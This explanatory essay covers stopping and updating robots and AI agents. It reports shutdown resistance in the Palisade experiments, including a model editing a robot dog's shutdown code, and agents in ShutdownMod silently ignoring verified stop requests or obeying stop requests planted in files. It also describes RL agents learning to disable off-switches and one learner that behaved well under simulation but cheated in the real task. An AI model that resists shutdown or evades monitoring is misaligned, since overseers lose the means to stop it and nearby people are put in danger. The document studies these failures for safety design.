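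An emergency stop, by contrast, is meant to work even when the person pressing it is wrong, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a failed one can kill someone. A robot arm with a good stop circuit therefore gains almost nothing from a theory of when it should agree to stop. But the game's choice to wait could help ordinary robots. A home robot that asks before moving something it is unsure about would avoid some accidents that have nothing to do with shutdown. If interrupting the person took away more than 6 points in the example, though, the robot would do better to go ahead without asking.

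### Palisade's tests in software and on a robot dog

Until recently the argument about shutdown was mostly theoretical. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, has now run experiments with large language models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions.

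According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The wording and position of the instruction both had large effects. Grok 4 resisted in only 2% of trials when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Models were also less likely to obey an instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than one in the user's message. Some models still interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time when explicitly instructed not to.

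Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, published in February 2026, describes a similar test on a physical robot. A language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and send it movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at the model's next action. After seeing a person press the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by modifying the code that carried it out. The model interfered in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Telling it to allow shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

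With only ten trials, the true rate on the physical robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if it were 52%, as in simulation, ten trials would produce three or fewer cases about one time in seven. Still, the test shows that a model controlling a real robot can interfere with its own shutdown when the means are available.

The model could interfere with the shutdown in this test because the button worked through software it could change. A hardwired stop would have opened the motor circuit when the person pressed it. The model would have had no chance to act before the motors lost power, and editing the code would not have affected them. The model might still have made the same three attempts, but the dog would have stopped each time.

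A robot that walks around can't trail a wire to a button on the wall, so a remote stop needs a radio link. The button can send a steady signal that permits movement until someone presses it, and a separate circuit on the robot can cut the power when the signal stops. If the signal arrives every tenth of a second and the circuit tolerates two missed signals, the robot loses power within about 0.3 seconds of the press. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 centimetres in that time. The European regulation requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazard.

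A model that expected someone to press the button could still move the dog in front of the button, or keep away from a person trying to reach a switch on the dog's back. Both tactics take more planning than editing a file, and Palisade's summary describes neither. A hardwired stop also wouldn't affect what a robot learns from being stopped repeatedly. For a company building a robot around a language model, the simplest lesson is to deny the model access to the stop. Robot engineers already had that rule, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens when a developer ignores it than of a hazard that needs a new safeguard.

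### Real and planted requests to stop

A separate circuit isn't enough, because people also stop machines by telling them to. Someone at home is more likely to shout "stop" at a robot than to look for its button, and the AI model then has to interpret the shout. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in software agents. The researchers took records of agents doing programming tasks, inserted a request to stop at some point in each, and had a model respond. The requests ranged from a plain stop instruction to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

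The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, using six kinds of request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask a separate program to check the request's digital signature to see whether it came from the trusted operator. A model that just kept working counted as not complying.

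Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming problems, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which requests arrived as plain text that the models could not verify. In a third test, they hid a request to stop inside files or search results that the agent read while working, and the correct response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

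| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available | Stopped for a planted request, no check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
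| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature to check, the models that obeyed real requests most readily also tended to obey fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of real requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 planted fakes. Fable 5 stopped for only one fake but ignored 23% of real requests. When it could check a signature, Fable 5 complied almost every time, so its earlier failures probably happened because it couldn't verify who sent the request. But in the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and confirmed that it was genuine.

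The models' stated reasons were often mundane, such as finishing work that was nearly complete. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". When no check was available, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the agent kept working without refusing or postponing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

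These figures come from programming, and the researchers blocked the agents' commands, so no machine was moving. The tests also can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to ask it to stop. They do allow a rough comparison with the red button, whose chance of failing was about four in a million. Four models had no failures in 3,000 tests each on the developers' sessions. If the tests were independent, that would rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000, and it rules out less here because many tests shared the same session. A spoken request to an AI model may therefore be a useful way to stop a robot, but no test so far comes close to justifying it as the only way.

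Planted requests matter more for robots than for programmers, since a prankster could hold up a sign announcing an emergency halt. The robot should stop whenever the chance that the request is real exceeds c/(c + h), where c is the harm from an unnecessary stop and h is the harm from ignoring a real request. For a factory arm, c might be $20 of lost production and h might be $7,700, the average Ohio injury claim. The arm should then stop even if the chance is only 0.3%. This is why anybody may press the button on a factory wall without proving who they are. If a false stop would do as much harm as a missed one, the threshold rises to 50%, and checking the source becomes worthwhile.

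An emergency stop shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. In ShutdownMod, the separate program reported that the signature was valid, and the model then chose what to do. On a robot, the same program can verify the signature and stop the motors itself.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The arithmetic for the factory arm works because a stopped arm usually does no harm. A humanoid stays upright only by moving its joints constantly, and it falls when they lose power. A humanoid that weighs 60 kilograms and stands 1.7 metres tall, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 500 joules as it falls to the floor. That is more than 1,600 times the energy of the small, slow arm that is subject to lenient requirements under the 2025 standard. If the humanoid toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second. Its knees might buckle and shorten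 the fall, but anyone standing beside it would still be in danger, possibly including the person who pressed the button.

The European regulation allows for this. An emergency stop must act quickly "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger a protective movement first. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. A sensible protective movement for a humanoid is to get down before the power goes off. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. If kneeling lowers the 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass to half a metre, the energy available in a fall drops to about 290 joules.

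But kneeling takes time, and it needs working motors, sensors and balance software. The button on a factory arm is trustworthy because it bypasses all of these, but a balancing robot would fall without them, so part of its stop has to be a program. The question raised by the robot dog therefore matters more for humanoids than for arms. The kneeling routine should run on a separate controller that the main AI model can't alter, and if the routine fails, cutting the power may be the least bad option left. Sárosi found that researchers have recently been studying controllers that cope with falls and broken parts, so engineers are working on this without any theory of shutdown resistance.

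Driverless cars have a similar problem. One that stops dead in a fast lane may cause a crash, so developers often program them to pull over. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over was the safe response to most faults, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was. A rule that a car must stay still after any collision until a person has checked around it would work like the manual reset on a factory robot, though it would leave some cars standing in traffic.

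*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that companies define approved "exit states" for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when its permission to work is withdrawn. For example, an arm holding a pan of hot oil might put it down before stopping, while an arm pressing on someone should release the pressure at once. This requires the robot to detect which situation it is in, which the Cruise taxi failed to do.

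ISO is developing a safety standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. The standard was still a proposal in April 2025, when a comment period announced by the British trade body MTA ended. By mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. If the group keeps to that schedule, the standard will be ready around mid-2028.

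The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose travel an operator fully controls. A second part, on complete installations, will come later. China will have rules sooner, as its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, the *Beijing Daily* reported in November 2026. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed the 60-kilogram humanoid has 7.5 joules of energy from walking, compared with the 500 joules from a fall, so a speed limit alone leaves most of the danger in place.

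### Does the shutdown problem deserve the effort?

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that existing arguments show it would be hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. He points out that preserving itself may help an agent achieve one goal, but the agent can have several goals, and some may include respect for what people want. Many goals would also be harder to achieve after a catastrophe, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

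Thorstad answers Thornley's theorem with the example of a dog that has something disgusting in its mouth. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner says so. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. A request gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to disobeying one. Thorstad also rejects a model by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), which assumes that every goal consistent with an agent's training is equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have no tendency to leave an albino snake alone, and current AI systems generalise much better than that.

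Thorstad notes that Schlatter and colleagues tested a single harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance to shutdown came from Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. This suggests that many of the models resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority.

Thorstad also objects that making agents accept shutdown can reduce their performance. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they gain nothing by delaying shutdown. Suppose such an agent can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long one. It chooses at random and averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets two. If the long run offers 100 coins, the indifferent agent averages 50.5 and loses almost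 half of what it could have had. Thorstad calls such a loss a "safety tax" and thinks developers shouldn't accept one until they have better evidence of the danger.

Defenders of the research have some answers. The developers of the indifferent agents know about the lost coins and accept the loss in exchange for an agent with no reason to resist. Thorstad partly relies on the idea that an agent unsure of people's wishes will defer to them, which the philosopher Sven Neth has disputed. Palisade's robot dog adds a second task to the one Thorstad discusses. ShutdownMod, which Thornley helped to write, appeared a few months after Thorstad's paper. It adds three collections of tasks and includes models that kept working after they had confirmed a clear request. It doesn't answer Thorstad directly, and its low overall rates partly support him. It also doesn't include a task in which carrying on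 would do serious harm, so the disagreement about catastrophes remains open.

The choice is easier for ordinary robots, because a hardwired stop doesn't make them work any worse when nobody is pressing it. It needs only a button, some wiring and a pair of relays. Training a factory arm to be indifferent to shutdown would cost far more and prevent none of the accidents in the injury record. Shutdown tests are more useful for robots that take spoken orders. If people in a home tell a robot to stop five times a day and it ignores 1% of those requests, it will ignore about one every three weeks. A manufacturer can find that out by testing the robot before selling it.

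## Robots that learn from being interrupted

A hardwired stop halts a robot whatever its program has learned, but a robot that keeps learning in service may also learn from the stop. Sometimes this is useful, as when a delivery cart that people keep stopping beside the same workbench learns to go another way. But the cart might also learn to avoid being stopped by traveling when its supervisor is away. Some containment researchers therefore try to make learning systems indifferent to interruption, while many robot researchers train robots to need fewer interruptions.

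### Two routes past a person

Suppose a cart can take a short route past someone working in a corridor, or a long route around them. A completed trip earns 10 points by the short route and 7 by the long one. On half of the short trips, somebody has to stop the cart to protect the worker, and the trip earns nothing. If the cart counts these interruptions when learning, it values the short route at 5 points and takes the long one. If it ignores them when learning, it still values the short route at 10, so it keeps going past the worker and keeps needing to be stopped.

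At 100 trips a day, the indifferent cart has to be stopped about 50 times. If the person pressing the button is too late once in 1,000 times, the cart will reach the worker about once every 20 days. The learner that counts interruptions is clearly better for ordinary safety.

That changes if the cart can block the way to the button and loses 1 point for doing so. For the learner that counts interruptions, the short route is then worth 9 points, more than the long route's 7, so it learns to block the button. The indifferent learner would lose a point by blocking it and gain nothing.

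### Why Q-learning ignores a stop and Sarsa doesn't

Both kinds of learner exist in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, defined such a program as safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, and so neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) called this work a new approach to corrigibility.

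Orseau and Armstrong's own example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside. The arithmetic is the same as for the cart, but here the robot plainly should be indifferent to being interrupted, because it did nothing wrong by going out.

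Their solution treats a stop as an action forced on the robot. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, Q-learning changes the estimate to

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

and Sarsa changes it to

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next.

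In the corridor, the cart can continue, worth 10, or halt, worth 0. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.1, and suppose the cart values entering the corridor at 10. When somebody stops it, Sarsa lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and over many trips the estimate settles around 5. Q-learning calculates 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, so the stop doesn't change its estimate.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard assumptions and that Sarsa is not. They also showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. In the corridor, that action is to keep going.

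The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation. If people always stopped it in the same place, it would never learn what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some presses of the button, but fewer as it learns. On one of their schedules, with the constant set to 1, the robot ignores 10% of presses on its hundredth visit to a place and 1% on its ten-thousandth. With a smaller constant, it would ignore fewer presses but learn more slowly. Even 1% would be far too many for an emergency stop. A manufacturer should use the update rule without the ignored presses, since a robot near people doesn't need to find out what happens when nobody stops it.

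Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has already given the robot the right rewards. This is true of the warehouse robot, but the cart's rewards leave out the danger to the worker. Indifference suits stops that have nothing to do with the robot's choices, such as rain or the end of a shift. When the robot's choice caused the stop, an indifferent robot ignores useful information unless its rewards already include it.

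### Tests on grids

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using a small simulated warehouse made of square cells. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. One cell on the direct path has a 50% chance of holding the agent until the run ends after 100 steps. If the direct path takes 10 steps, the agent scores about 40 points when it gets through and −100 when it is interrupted, for an average of −30. It can avoid this risk by taking a short detour to a button that disables the interruption.

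A2C, which learns from its own current behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, avoided this only after the researchers made it learn from the action it actually carried out instead of the one it had proposed. This matters for real robots. If the cart's log records "carry on" when someone has forced it to halt, carrying on appears to fail half the time, and even Q-learning will value the corridor at 5. An emergency stop that ends the run with no reward has the same effect.

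In another test, the agent could pick up a flask of whisky for a small reward, but doing so made most of its later moves random. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares both tests. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa much like the repaired one left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A learner that ignores changes to its actions does so whether a supervisor or damage causes them. On a robot, the equivalent of the whisky could be a movement that wears out a joint. Langlois and Everitt say a learner can handle both cases correctly if its designer can treat the stop as a forced action and the damage as part of the world.

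Langlois and Everitt also ran a test in which a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent cheated. An evolutionary method, which keeps whatever earns the most reward, learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Q-learning tried to cheat in both, and the supervisor caught it every time. They arguably prefer the second result because it makes the faulty reward obvious. The indifferent cart has the same advantage, since its fifty stops a day, though a nuisance, make it hard to miss that something is wrong with its rewards.

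### Moving an interrupted robot into a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) proposed hiding the interruption from the learning program. When someone presses the interrupt button, the program starts receiving simulated sensor readings and controlling a simulated body, while a person moves the real robot to safety. Afterwards, a frozen copy of the program controls the real robot as it goes back to work. The learning program regains control only when the copy reaches a place that earns the highest reward seen so far.

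Riedl and Harrison tested this on a grid where the robot earned 10 points for each step at its workplace and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. It could earn at most 9,967 points in 1,000 steps. With an ordinary button, it learned to disable the button before starting work, and earned 9,945. With the simulation, it left the button alone and recorded the full 9,967, although its real body spent 263 steps away from work. Without the gradual return, the robot's score fell to 9,758, and when the researchers moved the button and slightly changed the rewards, it disabled the button every time.

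A factory with people walking about is harder to simulate perfectly than a grid. The robot must also be unable to inspect or change the switch between real and simulated sensors. Riedl and Harrison offer no proof that the method works in every case. For the cart, the simulation would make things worse, because after each stop the simulated cart would finish its trip past the worker and earn 10 points. That reward would reinforce the choice that had just put someone in danger.

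### Robots that learn from human intervention

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach. Their robot receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, with no separate reward for doing the task. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes just before a collision has shown that something went wrong, but a car that copies the driver will learn to brake late instead of avoiding the situation.

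Using the method, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It reached 100% success after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including pauses and resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

In simulations, the robot's performance depended on when the supervisor stepped in. Luo and colleagues tested a task where a robot hand turns a pen, using a simulated supervisor with only about 10% of a reference expert's skill. When this supervisor stepped in at sensible moments, the robot scored 64 out of 100. When it stepped in at random, the score fell to 28, about the same as the score of the best method that copied the supervisor's actions.

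Like Q-learning, RLIF can learn from actions that its own program did not choose, but that doesn't make it safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers only interruptions that change the robot's actions, and in RLIF they also change the reward r. A robot that nobody can interrupt would get a perfect score under this reward. An arm fitting pegs for 20 minutes has little opportunity to exploit that, but a mobile robot that learns in a home for months has more.

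Later methods weaken the penalty or avoid it. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises several steps before an intervention, the last one most heavily. It does this only for the first few interventions in a run, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward. *UniIntervene* (2026) penalises each human intervention in its training objective. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes other methods that give human actions a higher value than the robot actions they replaced.

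Learning from interruptions works better if people intervene for a consistent reason. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Controlling a humanoid remotely is harder still, and *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections to humanoids as a mixture of good and bad examples. If people mostly step in because a robot is slow, penalizing every intervention may mainly teach it to hurry, which is bad for a robot that works near people.

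*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses the share of steps under human control as its main measure of progress during training. That share falls as a robot improves, but it would also fall if the robot kept out of the supervisor's reach or the supervisor stopped paying attention. A development team judged by this measure also has a reason to intervene late.

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the penalty by learning what the person did instead. The system stores the movement the robot proposed together with the person's correction, and a second model learns to predict such corrections and how much they vary. The robot must then stay close to the predicted correction where people are consistent, but has more freedom where they differ. If operators' corrections vary by 2 millimetres in height and 20 millimetres sideways, a 10-millimetre deviation counts 100 times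 as much in height as sideways, because the system divides each squared deviation by the variance.

On three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for RLT, an earlier method that also learns from corrections. When hanging up snack packets, BEE succeeded 85% of the time with a 17% intervention rate, while RLT succeeded 22% of the time with a 62% intervention rate. In a phone-charging task, the robot already succeeded 90% of the time before this training. BEE raised that to 100%. With the same amount of data, RLT lowered it to 58%, though RLT reached 97% with about three times as much data. Unlike BEE, RLT replaces the robot's proposal with the person's correction in its records. The methods also differ in other ways, so record-keeping may explain only part of the gap.

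BEE gives the robot less reason to evade a takeover than RLIF does, because it doesn't specifically reward the robot for preventing one. But BEE needs a correction to learn from, and an emergency stop doesn't provide one. If developers stored the stop as a demonstration, the robot would learn only to freeze.

### Charging for the hazard and keeping the stop neutral

One way to combine the two aims is to penalise dangerous behaviour directly. Suppose the cart loses 8 points whenever it comes too close to a person, whether or not anyone stops it, and its learning rule ignores the stop. A person is in the way on half of the short trips, so the short route is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points on average. The cart takes the long route, and blocking the button would gain it nothing.

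| What the learner counts | Short route | Long route | Short route, stop blocked | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward lost to stops | 5 | 7 | 9 | Block the stop, or take the long route if it can't |
| Neither stops nor danger | 10 | 7 | 9 | Take the short route |
| Danger only | 6 | 7 | 5 | Take the long route |

The penalty for approaching a person has to begin before the supervisor stops the cart. If the supervisor always halts the cart 2 metres from the worker and the penalty starts at 1 metre, the cart never receives it and learns that it can head for a person without penalty. Engineers can start the penalty farther from the worker, or train the cart in simulation, where it can safely get too close.

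The penalty must also exceed 6 points if somebody is in the corridor on half of the trips, or 30 points if somebody is there on one trip in ten. The learning method has to use the penalty, too. Leike and colleagues put two agents on a simulated island surrounded by water that would destroy them, and gave them a separate signal showing how far away the water was. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times while learning because neither method used the signal.

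A robot trained to reduce a penalty may learn to approach people from an angle that the sensor misses. The sensor that sets the penalty should therefore be separate from the one that triggers the automatic stop, for the same reason that developers should keep a monitor's warnings out of training. Some hazards are not covered by any sensor. If a person stops a robot because a box is about to slide off a shelf, that stop may be the only evidence of the danger.

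Engineers therefore shouldn't simply delete interrupted runs from the training data. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) showed that removing observations affected by interruptions can keep a group of learners safely interruptible, provided the learners can detect the interruptions. That helps if indifference to interruption is the only aim, but if engineers deleted the cart's interrupted trips, the remaining data would contain only trips on which nobody needed protection, so the corridor would look perfectly safe.

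It is better to keep emergency stops in a separate record that includes the movement the robot proposed, the movement it made, the sensor readings and the person's reason for stopping it. Engineers can then add a penalty or a boundary if the robot was stopped because of a danger, and collect demonstrations if it got stuck. *UniIntervene++* (2026) similarly divides interventions during training. A learned program handles routine ones, while human takeover remains as an external safety measure.

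Reviewing the cart's 50 daily stops at two minutes each would take 100 minutes, though the number of stops should fall once the right charge is in place. Some of the recorded reasons will also be wrong, since a person who pressed the button in a fright may not have known what the robot was about to do.

Only a robot that keeps learning in service needs a stop that doesn't affect what it learns, because a robot that finished learning before it was deployed can't learn to avoid its stop button. Its maker can still use the record of stops to train the next version, but the people who approve that version should check that any drop in stops comes from safer behavior and not from avoiding the button.

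## Approving the changes a learning robot makes to itself

Engineers can use a record of emergency stops to improve the next version of a robot, but the new version may have new faults. Update approval is the set of checks that a change to a robot's software or learned model must pass before the robot keeps and uses it. This looks like the area where containment research is most likely to help make ordinary robots safer, because any update can make a robot dangerous, whether an engineer wrote it or the robot produced it.

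*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to a gripping skill that makes the gripper squeeze 40% harder and skip a check that it is lined up with the object. The updated skill picks up more objects, and its force stays below the hard limit. But the rate of abnormal events rises from 5% to 18%, and the robot's procedure for recovering from a failed grip relied on the skipped check.

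A system that approves actions one at a time would miss this problem. *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the companion paper by Qin and colleagues, proposes a layer of this kind, which stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions in simulation. But every action of the new gripping skill is authorised. The danger shows up only when someone compares the new version with the old one.

### Recording what will change

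Approval starts with a record of exactly what the update changes. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) points out that the learned weights are only part of that record. A robot model may output numbers on a standard scale, which a settings file converts into physical movements. Suppose an output of 0.5 means half the maximum step. With a maximum of 2 centimetres, the arm moves 1 centimetre. If a technician installs settings with a maximum of 10 centimetres, the same output moves the arm 5 centimetres. The paper therefore treats the weights and settings together as the thing to approve. It also offers an automatic check that the settings are the intended ones, though passing it rules out only one kind of mistake.

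A robot that uses a general-purpose AI model can also change by storing new memories or rewriting its own tools. Dong and colleagues compare 29 research systems that do this. Eight keep every change without checking it, and four require only that the new code runs. Three check that the robot hasn't got worse at something it could already do. Most of the others check for better results on tasks, and the comparison doesn't list a safety test as the deciding condition for any of them. That would be a poor model for a robot that works near people, though it may be acceptable for a laboratory prototype.

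### Testing a change offline

Qin and colleagues' approval procedure treats each new version as a candidate and checks it in four ways before the robot may use it:

- Interface: can the robot's existing software still call the skill correctly?
- Policy: do the existing safety rules cover everything the new version may do?
- Behaviour: does it break rules, retry or behave abnormally more often than the old version?
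- Recovery: can the robot still stop safely and go back to the old version if the new one fails?

In a simulated test with 42 candidates, these checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty ones and accepted all 18 good ones. The six faulty candidates that got through were close to the limits. One type, for example, raised the rate of abnormal events by 4 percentage points, and the checks allowed up to 5. The researchers had planted faults of the kinds the checks were designed to find, so the checks would probably catch less than 75% of unexpected faults.

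Past failures make good tests for new versions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends collecting them and testing every update on them. Dong and colleagues describe a system called F4R that rebuilds real failures as simulated scenes and keeps only those where the current robot also fails. A factory could do the same with its emergency stops. If a cart once came too close to a worker in a corridor, every later version would have to pass the same corridor safely.

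No collection of tests covers everything, though. If a robot's instructions and surroundings vary in five ways, with ten options for each, there are 100,000 combinations. Pairwise testing, which *OGAM* (2026) uses to choose instructions, covers every combination of two options and could need as few as 100 tests here. But it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. *OGAM* therefore also uses the test runs to build a monitor, which checks whether the model's attention in a new run resembles its attention in successful ones.

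### Trying it under restrictions and comparing it with the old version

The candidate can next run in shadow mode. It receives the same live inputs as the old version, and engineers record what it would have done, but the old version still controls the robot. Of the faults that these two stages detected in Qin and colleagues' simulations, isolated tests found 60% and shadow mode found the other 40%. Only shadow mode revealed candidates that retried too often.

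Shadow mode can't show the results of the new version's movements, because the robot never makes them. If the new version would swing the arm wider, the camera still shows the result of the old, narrower swing. A physical trial is therefore eventually necessary, preferably behind a fence and at low speed, since an arm moving at a quarter of its normal speed has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy.

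Qin and colleagues also compared three ways of handling updates over six rounds, repeating the simulation 15 times. The table gives the average results in the final round.

| Approach | Tasks completed | Installed updates that led to unsafe behaviour | Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every update | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Install only approved updates | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

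Approval made the simulated robot safer. No installed update led to unsafe behaviour in any of the 90 rounds, although this rules out only rates above about 3%.

On these averages, approval kept about a quarter of the gain from unrestricted updating (1.9 of 7.4 percentage points), although Qin and colleagues write that it preserves most of the benefit. The results varied so much between repetitions that the true share could be quite different. In another of their tests, the procedure rejected every faulty candidate but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones, with the highest rate under the settings for workplaces shared with people. (The paper labels these figures false acceptances, but they appear to be false rejections, because it attributes them to stricter rejection and no faulty candidate got through.) Factory operators who lose most of their good updates this way will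 be tempted to loosen the checks.

Comparing versions can also improve performance. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment that varied only the rule for accepting proposed changes. Keeping a new version only if it beat the current one raised success on unseen tasks, while accepting every change did not.

### A robot can remember a task and forget to do it safely

The comparison has to measure safety separately from skill. A robot that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One common remedy adds a penalty for changing the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier tasks:

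penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight in the network, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimate is based on how strongly the weight affects the robot's choice of actions. The formula doesn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on three simulated robots. Two had to run without exceeding a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. The third, an arm, had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug.

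On the four-legged runner, the penalty cut the measure of forgetting from 0.022 to 0.008, but the average safety-violation score rose from about 9,200 to 11,100. That rise is within the variation between runs, so it isn't good evidence that forgetting less made the robot more dangerous, but it clearly didn't make the robot safe. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, also found that a method that forgot less could still violate safety heavily.

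Subtracting points for each violation worked much better on the runners. The four-legged robot's score fell to about 300, though its reward was also about a quarter lower. On the arm, the same change cut violations by about four fifths, but task completion fell from 88% to 14%. Coursey and colleagues also tried letting the network forget the weights associated with unsafe behaviour, but this didn't reliably reduce violations.

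Another method, designed to respect safety limits while learning, completed 85% of the arm's tasks. Its violations jumped when the task changed from closing the tap to pushing the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task came up a second time. An average over all of training would partly hide these jumps, so engineers should run safety tests immediately after a change as well as later.

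In these simulations, the task changed suddenly and the learning methods received a signal each time. A real robot whose gearbox slowly wears out gets no such signal, but it also has less to adapt to at once. The finding still matters for a robot that never learns after delivery, because its maker may retrain the model on new tasks before the next release. The maker should then repeat the old safety tests, even if the new version performs the old tasks perfectly.

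### Permission to keep a change and permission to operate

A robot that improves itself needs a rule for which changes to keep. Zhou and colleagues distinguish keeping a change, which means that later versions will build on it, from release, which is permission to operate physically under stated conditions. A robot might keep a faster way of stacking boxes that worked in simulation and train further from it, while the factory still forbids using that method near people.

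A restricted physical trial needs its own permission to operate, because the robot has to move before anyone knows whether the change is worth keeping. If a high test score automatically gave permission to operate, a change could reach the factory floor because it helped the robot complete more tasks in an empty simulated room.

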